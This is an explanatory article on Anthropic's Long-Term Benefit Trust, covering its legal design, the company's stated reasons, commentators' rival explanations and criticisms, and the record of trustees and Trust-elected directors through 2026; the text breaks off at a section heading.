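# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: the company's stated reasons and how they were received

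## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and what are the rival explanations of it?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with the power to elect a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to give the public's interest more weight in decisions about very powerful AI. It also disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Commentators have since disagreed about why a company would create such a body and let stockholders change it. Their disagreement depends on a few points of company and trust law.

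### Directors, stockholders and shares

A corporation's board of directors picks the chief executive and oversees management. Stockholders normally elect the directors and can remove them. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it noted that stockholders can also sue directors who neglect their duties, and that companies often pay directors in shares, so directors gain when stockholders do. Customers and the general public have no comparable influence over directors, whatever those directors privately think about the public interest.

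Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Each company states its benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked through copies of Anthropic's certificate, found that the stated benefit included "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 version and "the long term benefit of humanity" in the later ones.

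A director meets the duty to balance with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Directors owe no legal duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. So directors may put safety ahead of profit, but hardly anyone can make them do it, and stockholders who dislike the choice can still vote them out. Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for adding to the public benefit form.

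The Trust works through a special class of stock. A share usually carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two by issuing classes of stock on different terms. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, its Class N stock has the same economic rights as the ordinary shares but normally no vote. Its holders are mostly business partners. Class T stock, which only the Trust holds, has no economic rights but carries the right to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board.

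*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described the financial claim of the Class T shares in 2023 as "very small". Morley is a law professor at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three were in a position to know, because they worked on the design and drafting for Anthropic. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong by the pseudonymous loops, reports that an amendment in September 2026 merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. The number of shares hardly matters, since the power belongs to the class.

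### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, and those people can go to court if the trustees misuse it. English law does not recognise a private trust that has a purpose but no such people. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* traces this rule to the case of Morice v Bishop of Durham, where the judge insisted on "somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". Charitable trusts are exempt because the Attorney General can enforce them.

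Delaware removed the obstacle by statute. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a trust for a declared purpose is valid if that purpose is attainable, even when the trust is not charitable and has no identifiable beneficiary. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is this kind of trust, which lawyers call a purpose trust. Its trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic pursues profit alongside its mission and the interests of the people it affects, a purpose that mirrors the company's own.

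Because the Trust has no beneficiary who could take the trustees to court, someone else must be able to, and the statute lets a trust's founders name that person or group in its terms. Here the terms are in the trust agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' powers and duties. Morley and colleagues wrote that the agreement allows the Trust to be enforced by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. No one on that list represents humanity, whose long-term benefit is the Trust's purpose, though it is hard to see who could have. On this description, any legal pressure on the trustees will come from the company and its owners.

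### From committee to Trust

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its Series A, the first of its lettered funding rounds, in 2021, soon after the company was founded. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic spent the interval reworking the legal structure and looking for members. It had help from Morley, Berger and Simmerman, other lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. Part of their job was to "red team" the design, or look for ways an opponent could defeat it.

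When its Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create the Class T stock, which gave the Trust its power over the board. At the same time, it created a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill.

Accounts of when the Trust was set up differ by a few weeks. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), dates the arrangement to June 2023, based on the company's certificates and conversations with people who know its history. For *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman (2024) ordered the certificate from Delaware, and a reader of that post quoted a clause under which the Trust's power reaches its full extent by 24 May 2027 at the latest. Anthropic had promised a Trust-elected majority within four years, so that period probably began in late May 2023. Both dates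 fall well before November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, dismissed its chief executive and came close to destroying the company. Much of the later commentary was written with that episode in mind, but the people who designed the Trust could not have known about it.

Anthropic announced the Trust alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, about four months after the amendment. The policy set out the safety and security measures the company must have in place as its models become more capable. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

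The announcement named five trustees:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a development charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and chair of the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which does research on AI safety
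- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed projects of the effective altruism movement

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, and said it had looked for good character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. According to a press report in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024), the company's executives chose them, looking for expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic's chief executive and president sit on the board. In either case, the people whom the Trust was supposed to check selected its first members. Someone had to choose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal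 Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July 2026.

### Three explanations

Anthropic publicly argued for the Trust on the grounds that AI may do great good or harm to people who have no say in the company, and that ordinary corporate governance gives directors little reason to care about them. This supports having some outside check, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose this one, which stockholders can override. Commentators have offered three kinds of explanation.

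One explanation is self-binding, which means limiting one's choices now for fear that temptation or pressure will lead to bad ones later. Founders who expect impatient investors and fast competitors might give power over the board to people with no financial stake before the pressure arrives. Morley and colleagues described the motive in much this way, writing that Anthropic wanted a legal architecture to "commit the company to safety and responsibility" while still allowing profits.

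A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested that the Trust might instead exist to give the company's leaders more freedom, by leaving stockholders no claim against them for putting profit second. Someone replied that public benefit status already does this. That is right about lawsuits, but stockholders in a public benefit corporation can still vote out directors who disappoint them. The Class T stock removes that power for every seat the Trust controls. Such a trust therefore constrains future stockholders at least as much as the founders who set it up.

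The investor-reassurance explanation starts from the opposite worry, that the trustees might do too much. Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can overrule investors in the name of a mission and answer to nobody. They know of only three companies that have had them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's began a fight over sales in Israel that cost the parent company, Unilever, billions of dollars in market value. It ended with those sales secure in perpetuity, the reverse of what the directors wanted. Investors who know that history will want a way out. In Fried and Reiter's view, this can explain why Anthropic let a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the trustees, a provision they call a "kill switch". Fortune (2026) took up their argument as Anthropic was heading toward a stock market listing.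 The argument explains the stockholders' power to dismiss the trustees more than it explains the Trust itself, since a company that cared only about reassuring investors would not have created the trustees.

The remaining explanation is that the Trust is a signal, a visible step meant to convince others of Anthropic's intentions or qualities. The likely audience is staff, who could work for a competitor, and policymakers, who must decide how far to let AI companies govern themselves. Stein-Perlman came close to this view in 2024, observing that Anthropic mostly brought up the Trust as evidence that it could put safety above profit, while keeping the details to itself. A signal can be sincere, since a company with excellent intentions also wants people to believe in them. Economists usually consider a signal convincing if an insincere company would lose too much by copying it.

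### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ on how hard the Trust should be to undo. If Anthropic was binding itself, the Trust should be hardest to undo for the people whose future judgment the founders feared, and should become harder to undo as the stakes rise. There could still be some way out, because founders trying an untested design have reason to worry about locking in a mistake. If the aim was to reassure investors, they should be able to gather the necessary votes without the founders' help, so who holds the voting shares matters as much as the percentage the rules require. If the Trust was meant as a signal, it only has to look durable to its audience. When that audience cannot check how hard the Trust is to undo, a low barrier would work as well as a high one and constrain the company less.

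The explanations also differ on who should see the terms. Self-binding requires at least one outsider who knows the terms and can act on a breach. Publication is not strictly necessary, though it makes backsliding easier to spot. Reassurance requires only that investors can read the terms before they invest. If the Trust is a signal, a company with strong terms gains by publishing them, while one with weak terms does better to advertise the Trust and keep the contract private. Anyone can order the certificate of incorporation from Delaware, but the trust agreement was still unpublished when loops wrote in early October 2026. Stein-Perlman had concluded from the secrecy that the terms were probably weak. That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not strong, because the company's voting agreement and its contract on investors' rights were also private, and companies that have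 not yet gone public commonly keep such documents private.

Finally, the explanations differ on how much publicity to expect, and for whom. A promise binds whether or not it is public, so a company that only wanted to bind itself would have little reason to publicize the Trust, except that a public promise is more embarrassing to break. A company reassuring investors would talk mainly to them and emphasize the override. A company signalling its commitment to safety would talk to everyone else, emphasize the trustees' independence, and mention the Trust whenever that commitment was questioned. The timing in 2023 offers a small hint. The Series C investors bought their stock under the amended certificate months before the September announcement, so the announcement was not what reassured them.

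More than one of these explanations can be true. The founders may have wanted to bind the company, their lawyers may have added the override so that investors would accept it, and the people who wrote the announcement may have been thinking of recruits. Morley and colleagues, in the same short article, gave commitment as the founders' motive and described the override as a safeguard for stockholders. The most useful evidence is therefore a term that fits one explanation well and another poorly. The size of the supermajority required for an override may be such a term. Anthropic arranged for it to grow as the trustees' power grew. That makes sense for a company binding itself more tightly over time, but much less sense for one trying to reassure investors, because the override becomes harder to use just as they have more to lose.

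## What reasons did Anthropic give in 2023?

Anthropic's argument for the Trust starts from stockholders' power over directors. Corporate lawyers have long disputed whether directors may put customers or the public first. Anthropic took no side in its September 2023 announcement, because it needed only the weaker claim, which is hard to deny, that the main accountability mechanisms in company law all push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

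### Costs that fall on outsiders

The next step in Anthropic's argument uses the economic concept of an externality, a cost or benefit that a deal between two parties places on someone who never agreed to it. Anthropic's examples of harmful externalities were pollution from factories, the danger that banks pose to the whole financial system, and the national security risks of making weapons. Education and research have helpful externalities. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain for terms that reflect how the deal affects them, but the general public has no contract and cannot bargain. Anthropic concluded that the larger a company's externalities are, the less its ordinary governance will serve the public.

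*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives an example that helps to test this conclusion. A company can make $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or $100 while causing none. The clean option is better for society, because the dirty one yields only $90 after subtracting the pollution, but an owner who cares only about money will choose the dirty one. Suppose that each owner gives harm to others a weight λ, from 0 for indifference to 1 for counting it in full. An owner will choose the clean option only if λ is greater than the extra profit divided by the damage, here 50/60, or five sixths, and few owners give harm to others that much weight.

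If the damage is $600 instead, the threshold drops to one twelfth, and even an owner who cares only a little about the harm will choose the clean option. Large externalities therefore defeat ordinary governance when the people in control ignore the harm, doubt that it is real, or feel that the decision is out of their hands, rather than through their size alone. Hart and Zingales worry most about owners who do not feel responsible. If the clean company is worth $100 and the dirty one $150, a buyer can offer $120 and profit by making the company dirty. Each small stockholder knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, so even those who would have voted for the clean option sell. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". A buyer of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not get the Trust's board seats, at least without enough votes to override the trustees.

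Anthropic then argued that AI may create larger externalities than any earlier technology, from national security risks, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity" to enormous benefits to safety and health. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave TIME a similar list in May 2024, starting with the risk that AI models develop autonomy. Anthropic's other factual premise was that AI was advancing too fast for the kinds of laws and social norms that restrain other hazardous industries. That was a fair description in September 2023, since the European Union did not adopt its AI Act until 2024.

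### A stockholder with no interest in profit

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation. In a Stanford talk transcribed in STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a member of the founding team recalled that the founders had also considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. They chose the public benefit form because it let them pursue a mission and still issue shares to investors.

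But the form lets directors weigh the public interest without requiring them to. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, described it to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate". Even that flexibility may add little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that courts already defer to directors of ordinary corporations who decide with care and have no conflict of interest.

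Anthropic's solution was to create "a different kind of stockholder", the Trust, which would have no interest in profit. If only stockholders can hold directors to account, the Trust could use that power to give the directors it chose a reason to weigh the public benefit. The board could also draw on the trustees' knowledge of subjects such as AI safety and national security. The arrangement required no change in the law.

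It is less clear what would motivate the trustees to act. Without a financial interest they have no motive to favour profit, but they also lose nothing in particular if they neglect the public. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the question of who will police the Trust. Stockholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who let a dangerous but profitable plan go ahead. Anthropic was relying on having picked conscientious people. Many charities do the same, often successfully, but it is odd for an argument about incentives to depend so much on character.

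According to the same chapter, stockholders may not have been the right people to worry about. Anthropic had described workers and suppliers as able to protect themselves by bargaining. But in an AI company they often own shares too, and they can do far more damage than an ordinary investor by resigning or cutting off computing power. OpenAI's investors had no vote over its board, yet employees' threats to leave for Microsoft led the board to take back the chief executive it had dismissed five days earlier. The Trust offers no protection against that kind of pressure. Staff do not always press for profit, though. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) notes that employees of technology companies have objected to harmful uses of their companies' products.

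### Extreme events and ordinary business

Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of everyday decisions and ordinary commercial strategy. It thought public benefit and stockholder returns were mostly aligned in those areas, because safety research needs the most advanced models and commercial success helps to pay for them. Anthropic also hoped to encourage a "race to the top", in which AI companies push each other towards safer practices. A company has to be commercially viable to influence such a race.

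Anthropic meant the Trust for "extreme events" and gave two examples. The trustees could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to give those models "nation-state level security", which roughly means protection good enough to keep out a hostile government. In both cases, the leaders might be tempted to put being first to market above everything else. Israel told TIME that every extra week of testing makes safety researchers more confident, but that a company also benefits from each week it has the best model on sale. Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into releasing a model it was unsure about.

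Anthropic later gave the trustees a small part in such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages from the company's safety policy under which executives who decide to release a model tell the board and the Trust before doing so. The trustees also receive reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. They can object, but the quoted passages give them no veto.

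The line between extreme events and ordinary business is hard to draw. Releasing models is ordinary business for an AI company, and every launch raises the question of how long to test. The Trust's main power is to choose directors, who vote on everything. That power is also too slow for a sudden emergency. In a crisis that lasted a weekend, the trustees' influence would come mainly through the directors they had already chosen and what those directors expected the trustees to do afterwards. Anthropic's statement about extreme events was a forecast of how the trustees would behave, not a legal limit on them, and some observers think the forecast has turned out wrong in an unexpected direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

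Anthropic also called the Trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". It said this was why the trustees' power would grow in stages, which would leave time to correct mistakes. It also hypothesized that a young company works best with simple governance and few people to satisfy, and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. Anthropic also cited the Trust's experimental nature as its reason for letting stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

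The label "experiment" was accurate. Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who had advised the company, told TIME that nothing exactly like the Trust had been tried, to his knowledge. But an experiment needs some idea of what would count as failure, and Anthropic did not say how, when or by whom the Trust would be judged. If the Trust exists for rare events, several quiet years reveal little about whether it works. Meanwhile, the company could describe the Trust as tentative when people found faults in it and cite it as evidence of good intentions the rest of the time. The label was still in use in November 2026, when Frazier discussed the company's "experiment in corporate governance" with the law professor Roberto Tallarita in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

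### What the company's lawyers added

On 28 October 2023, five weeks after the announcement, Morley and colleagues published their own account on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. They repeated that AI may become immensely powerful and that outside laws and norms did not yet constrain the companies building it. They left out the economics of externalities and the restriction to extreme events, and instead cited the founders' "deep commitment" to social good and belief that safety and social benefit "go hand in hand" with profits. On this view, Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

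Anthropic had written mostly about giving directors accountability and incentives, whereas its lawyers wrote about committing the company. The lawyers also emphasized profit more, calling the Trust a "modest experiment" by which Anthropic hoped to achieve both profit and the public good.

This version has a gap. If safety and profit always went together, pursuing profit would be enough to keep the company safe, and it would have no need to commit itself to safety. Anthropic had allowed for conflicts between the two by claiming they were compatible only in "most" day-to-day decisions. The lawyers dropped that qualification, perhaps because they were writing a short post for people who advise investors.

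They also had a practical reason to stress profit. In a 2024 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Matteo Gatti summarized Tallarita's argument that an AI company which truly barred itself from pursuing profit would attract less capital than rivals that stayed vague about it.

Morley and colleagues disclosed that they were paid advisers describing their own work, and lawyers cannot reveal a client's less flattering motives even if they know of them. Their account is therefore good evidence of what the documents contain but weaker evidence of why the founders wanted them. It is most believable where it reports facts that don't flatter the client, such as that the company may withhold some information from the trustees. Wilson Sonsini, the firm of two of the three authors, was still listed as Anthropic's counsel in the prospectus the company filed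 in October 2026.

### Why not leave it to regulation?

The usual remedy for an externality is government action, through taxes, liability or rules. Anthropic's own examples are factories, banks and arms makers, which are among the most heavily regulated businesses. Its argument about externalities therefore seems to support regulating AI companies at least as well as it supports a private trust.

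Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, cites companies that profited from tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline, whose stockholders often kept the gains while society paid for the damage. He considers it dangerous to believe that developers deserve trust because their technology is new. He thanks David Berger, one of the Trust's designers, for prompting his interest in the subject. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive when they sat on its board, reached a similar conclusion from experience. In an article that TIME quotes, they wrote that self-regulation without outside oversight will be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives".

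Hart and Zingales give the best answer to this, although they were writing about companies in general, years before the Trust existed. They were replying to the economist Milton Friedman, who held that companies should make money and leave social problems to individuals and governments. His view works for charity, since stockholders can give away their dividends as easily as the company can, but not when the profit and the damage come from the same act and nobody can cheaply undo the damage afterwards. A stolen AI model is such a case, because its owner cannot recall it. Hart and Zingales add that some duties are hard to write into regulations, and that politics is often slow or blocked. In those conditions they call action by companies "a reasonable substitute" for political change.

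But they wanted companies to put such questions to a vote of stockholders instead, because the people who ultimately own most shares are ordinary savers with ethical concerns. They doubted that benefit corporations, which resemble Anthropic's legal form, would find missions clear enough to enforce. Such a vote was not really open to Anthropic in 2023. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes, a private startup must raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions and cannot turn to the general public.

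So the externality argument supports a private check while the law is still weak, but it does not show that such a check is enough. The Trust covers one company, while a regulation can cover its rivals too. Hart and Zingales describe a market with two sellers, where the cleaner one has higher costs and loses all its customers to the dirtier one, so the damage happens anyway. Tallarita, in the article that Gatti reviewed, allows that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase" but wants governments to take over. Anthropic appears to accept a similar view. One of the goals it measures itself against in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that AI safety becomes a universal practice "backstopped by law".

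How long the transition lasts depends partly on the companies. Strine complains that technology firms advertise their ethics while lobbying against effective rules. A company that justifies its private safeguards on the grounds that the law is slow should at least not slow it down further. Its lobbying record is better evidence of whether it is doing so than its corporate structure.

### Experts chosen by the company

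The argument also depends on the trustees looking after the public's interests, although the public had no part in choosing them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the first five trustees, whom Anthropic selected, as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they elect a successor. The lawyers compared this process to the way a hospital board fills its seats. Hart and Zingales think that self-renewing boards generally work well in charitable foundations, because each generation picks like-minded people and so preserves the founder's wishes. That is a good reason to expect the Trust to preserve the values of Anthropic's founders, but not to expect it to follow the public's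 values.

The public was also absent when the lawyers drew up the terms. Gatti raises this as a general problem in his review for Jotwell, because a society that relies on contracts to control companies needs someone to negotiate for it, and corporate lawyers work for the managers or investors who pay them.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), published two months after the announcement, suggested almost the same legal structure as Anthropic's, but with different people in charge. A purpose trust would hold a "golden share" able to outvote all the others, and a committee would govern the trust. The committee's members would either be a representative sample of the public, drawn by lot, or be elected by the company's stakeholders.

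On 17 October 2023, four weeks after it announced the Trust, Anthropic published an experiment in which members of the public helped write the principles for training a model. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than the company's did. The essay concludes that public participation is technically feasible and that authority over AI belongs in public institutions.

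Anthropic claimed that the trustees could weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders' because they had relevant expertise and no financial interest. In its defence, it never claimed that they represented the public. Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes technical knowledge and access to confidential material, which is an argument for specialists. The trustees have continued to cite expertise to justify their choices. When Anthropic announced in January 2026 that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining them, their chair praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. It is also fair to compare the trustees with the investors who would otherwise choose the directors, and who have no duty to consider the public.

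This defence addresses doubts about the trustees' competence better than doubts about their legitimacy. Judges and central bankers are unelected experts too, but elected governments usually appoint them and can change the laws they work under. Nobody outside Anthropic gave the trustees their authority. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic had done a good job on its structure, but he called such structures "extremely illegitimate" as a way of governing the most advanced AI.

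### When safety and profit disagree

The Trust makes no difference when the safer decision is also the more profitable one, because directors who answered only to investors would decide the same way. It matters only when safety and profit conflict, and Anthropic's two examples are plausible conflicts. Customers will not notice most of what a company spends on keeping foreign intelligence services out, and they may prefer a rival's model that is available now to a safer one next month. If such a decision could contribute to a catastrophe, these conflicts need not be common to justify setting up a trust.

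The argument for harmony can also be stretched to cover the exceptions, which is a harder problem. If safety research requires the most advanced models, then any delay that costs the company its lead also harms its safety research, and the directors can approve a hasty launch in the name of the mission. Colson thought that Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up with the leaders. He expected that if it ran short of money, the board might face a difficult choice between collapse and a compromise with a large technology company. Directors in that position could sincerely believe that the compromise served humanity. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is morally acceptable to do harm that a competitor would otherwise do.

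Trustees without shares could be most useful here. A director whose wealth depends on the launch has a financial reason to accept the argument for launching. The trustees gain nothing by accepting it, so they can ask whether the company would really lose its lead by delaying, and whether the lead is worth the risk. But they may agree with the founders that safety depends on staying ahead, since the company is unlikely to have chosen initial trustees who thought its whole strategy was a mistake. Even trustees who disagreed could not stop a launch themselves and would have to choose directors willing to do so.

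## How do the trustees choose directors, and how have they used that power?

The trustees influence Anthropic's decisions mainly through the directors they choose. Their right to remove those directors matters at least as much as their right to elect them, because a director the trustees couldn't remove would have no particular reason to listen to them.

### From one director to a majority

When the Trust began, Anthropic's board had five seats. Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust would at first elect one of the five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised in its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the Trust would in any event elect a majority of the board within four years.

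Under the certificate of incorporation, as Stein-Perlman reads it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust could elect a second director from July 2024 and a third from November 2024. The third was due on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first, so the board must have made that determination in about March 2024. Fundraising therefore brought forward the trustees' power to elect a majority of the board by two and a half years.

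Tying the phase-in to fundraising fits Anthropic's view that a company needs more checks as its effects on society grow. The money an AI company has raised is a rough measure of those effects, since much of it pays for the computing power to train larger models. But the directors had some control over the timing, because they decided when the total had passed $6 billion. The fixed date in 2027 limited how long they could delay the phase-in. The eight-month gap gave the trustees time to look for a candidate.

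Because the trustees' power to choose directors was phased in, the other directors could outvote anyone the trustees had chosen until more than a year after the announcement. Anthropic was assuming that the decisions it most wanted the trustees to influence would come later.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

The Trust has seats for five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. It also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, whose role is to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts. Morley and colleagues said the short terms were meant to make the trustees re-evaluate each other often. Short terms make it easier to replace a trustee who neglects the job, but also to drop an awkward colleague.

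The trustees must consult the company when choosing new trustees and on certain other matters. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this consultation matters. When Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, was joining the Trust, he mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president, and with the Trust's team. Candidates normally meet the people they will oversee, but these meetings also give those people a chance to discourage a candidate they dislike, even without a formal veto.

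Anthropic pays the trustees only for their time and service. This protects their independence while they serve, but cannot remove every interest a trustee might have in staying on good terms with the company. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did on the Trust, and a former trustee may be a useful voice among the executives, but later trustees now know that such a move is possible.

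Under a separate agreement with the company, the trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues gave two examples of grounds for the company to refuse: to keep customers' information confidential, and to avoid expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the Trust. These exceptions are narrow on paper, but the trustees have to know what to ask for, and part-time overseers of a fast-moving company may not. The right to "resources" could help, since it seems broad enough to cover a request for analysts or technical advice.

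The company must also warn the Trust before it takes certain major steps. From July 2024 it had to give five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock that carries at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, although he admitted that he did not know how much trouble that would cause. loops found that the company must also give notice before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, and presumed that the purpose was to let the Trust act through its directors. Five days gives the trustees time to call directors or even replace one, but little time to work out whether a complicated deal is dangerous. A warning is also of limited use to the trustees if their directors are in the minority.

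The Trust can elect and remove its own directors but has no vote on the other matters that stockholders generally decide, according to Anthropic's October 2026 filing. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, set the budget for safety research or order the company to withhold a model. They also cannot dictate how their directors vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and must use their own judgment.

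Some press accounts have credited the trustees with more power than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the Trust can block important decisions. That is true in the sense that a board with a Trust-elected majority can vote a proposal down. But the 2023 descriptions of the Trust mention advance notice of such decisions, which is much weaker than a veto.

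There may also be limits on whom the trustees can elect. In early October 2026, loops noticed that the certificate implied the Trust was a party to the company's unpublished voting agreement, which might commit the Trust to fill its seats in particular ways. The public offering that followed brought one definite limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a board committee can refer the trustees' choice for one of their four seats to a vote of the company's employees.

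### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table shows how the membership of the Trust and the board changed. The last column counts the Trust-elected directors in office.

| Date | Event | Trustees | Trust-elected directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names the first five trustees | 5 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves the Trust | 4 | 0 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves the Trust | 3 | 0 |
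| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the election of Jay Kreps | 3 | 1 |
| July 2024 | The Trust may elect a second director | 3 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The Trust may elect a third director | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins the board | 3 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins the Trust | 4 | 2 |
| January 2026 | Cuéllar joins the Trust; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson leave | 3 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board | 3 | 3 (probably) |
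| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins the board | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves the board | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins the Trust | 4 | 3 of 6 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves the Trust | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins the Trust | 4 | 3 of 6 |

The Trust was slow to begin choosing directors. A 2023 Vox article, quoted in Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, said the Trust would elect its first director that autumn. Anthropic announced the choice of Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent, in May 2024. By then two of the five trustees had left. In June, Stein-Perlman called it "pretty concerning" that the Trust had neither replaced them nor filled another empty seat on Anthropic's board.

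The Trust had three members for over a year after Christiano left. Fontaine's arrival brought it to four. It went back to three in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is now the only one of the original five trustees left.

When the Trust again had three members, Kingston, a business ethics professor, wondered in an online discussion whether investors had used their supermajority to reduce its size. Apparently they had not, since Kahn reported in October that Stubbs was filling one of two open seats. Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. His appointment left the Trust with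 four members and one vacancy. It had not had all five members since Matheny left nearly three years earlier.

Because of these vacancies, only three trustees were in office each time Anthropic announced one of the four directors in the table. The trustees may have made some of the choices earlier, and Christiano could have taken part in choosing Kreps before leaving in April. But if three trustees decided by majority, two people could choose a director. The designers had planned for five trustees with varied expertise, and a smaller group has less of that expertise and depends more on its chair.

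The directors come mainly from large companies. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and later worked in Donald Trump's White House. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and that Hastings is the lead independent director. None of them made a career in AI safety, but Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing hazardous products before selling them, and the trustees may have wanted that experience.

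### When did the Trust hold a majority?

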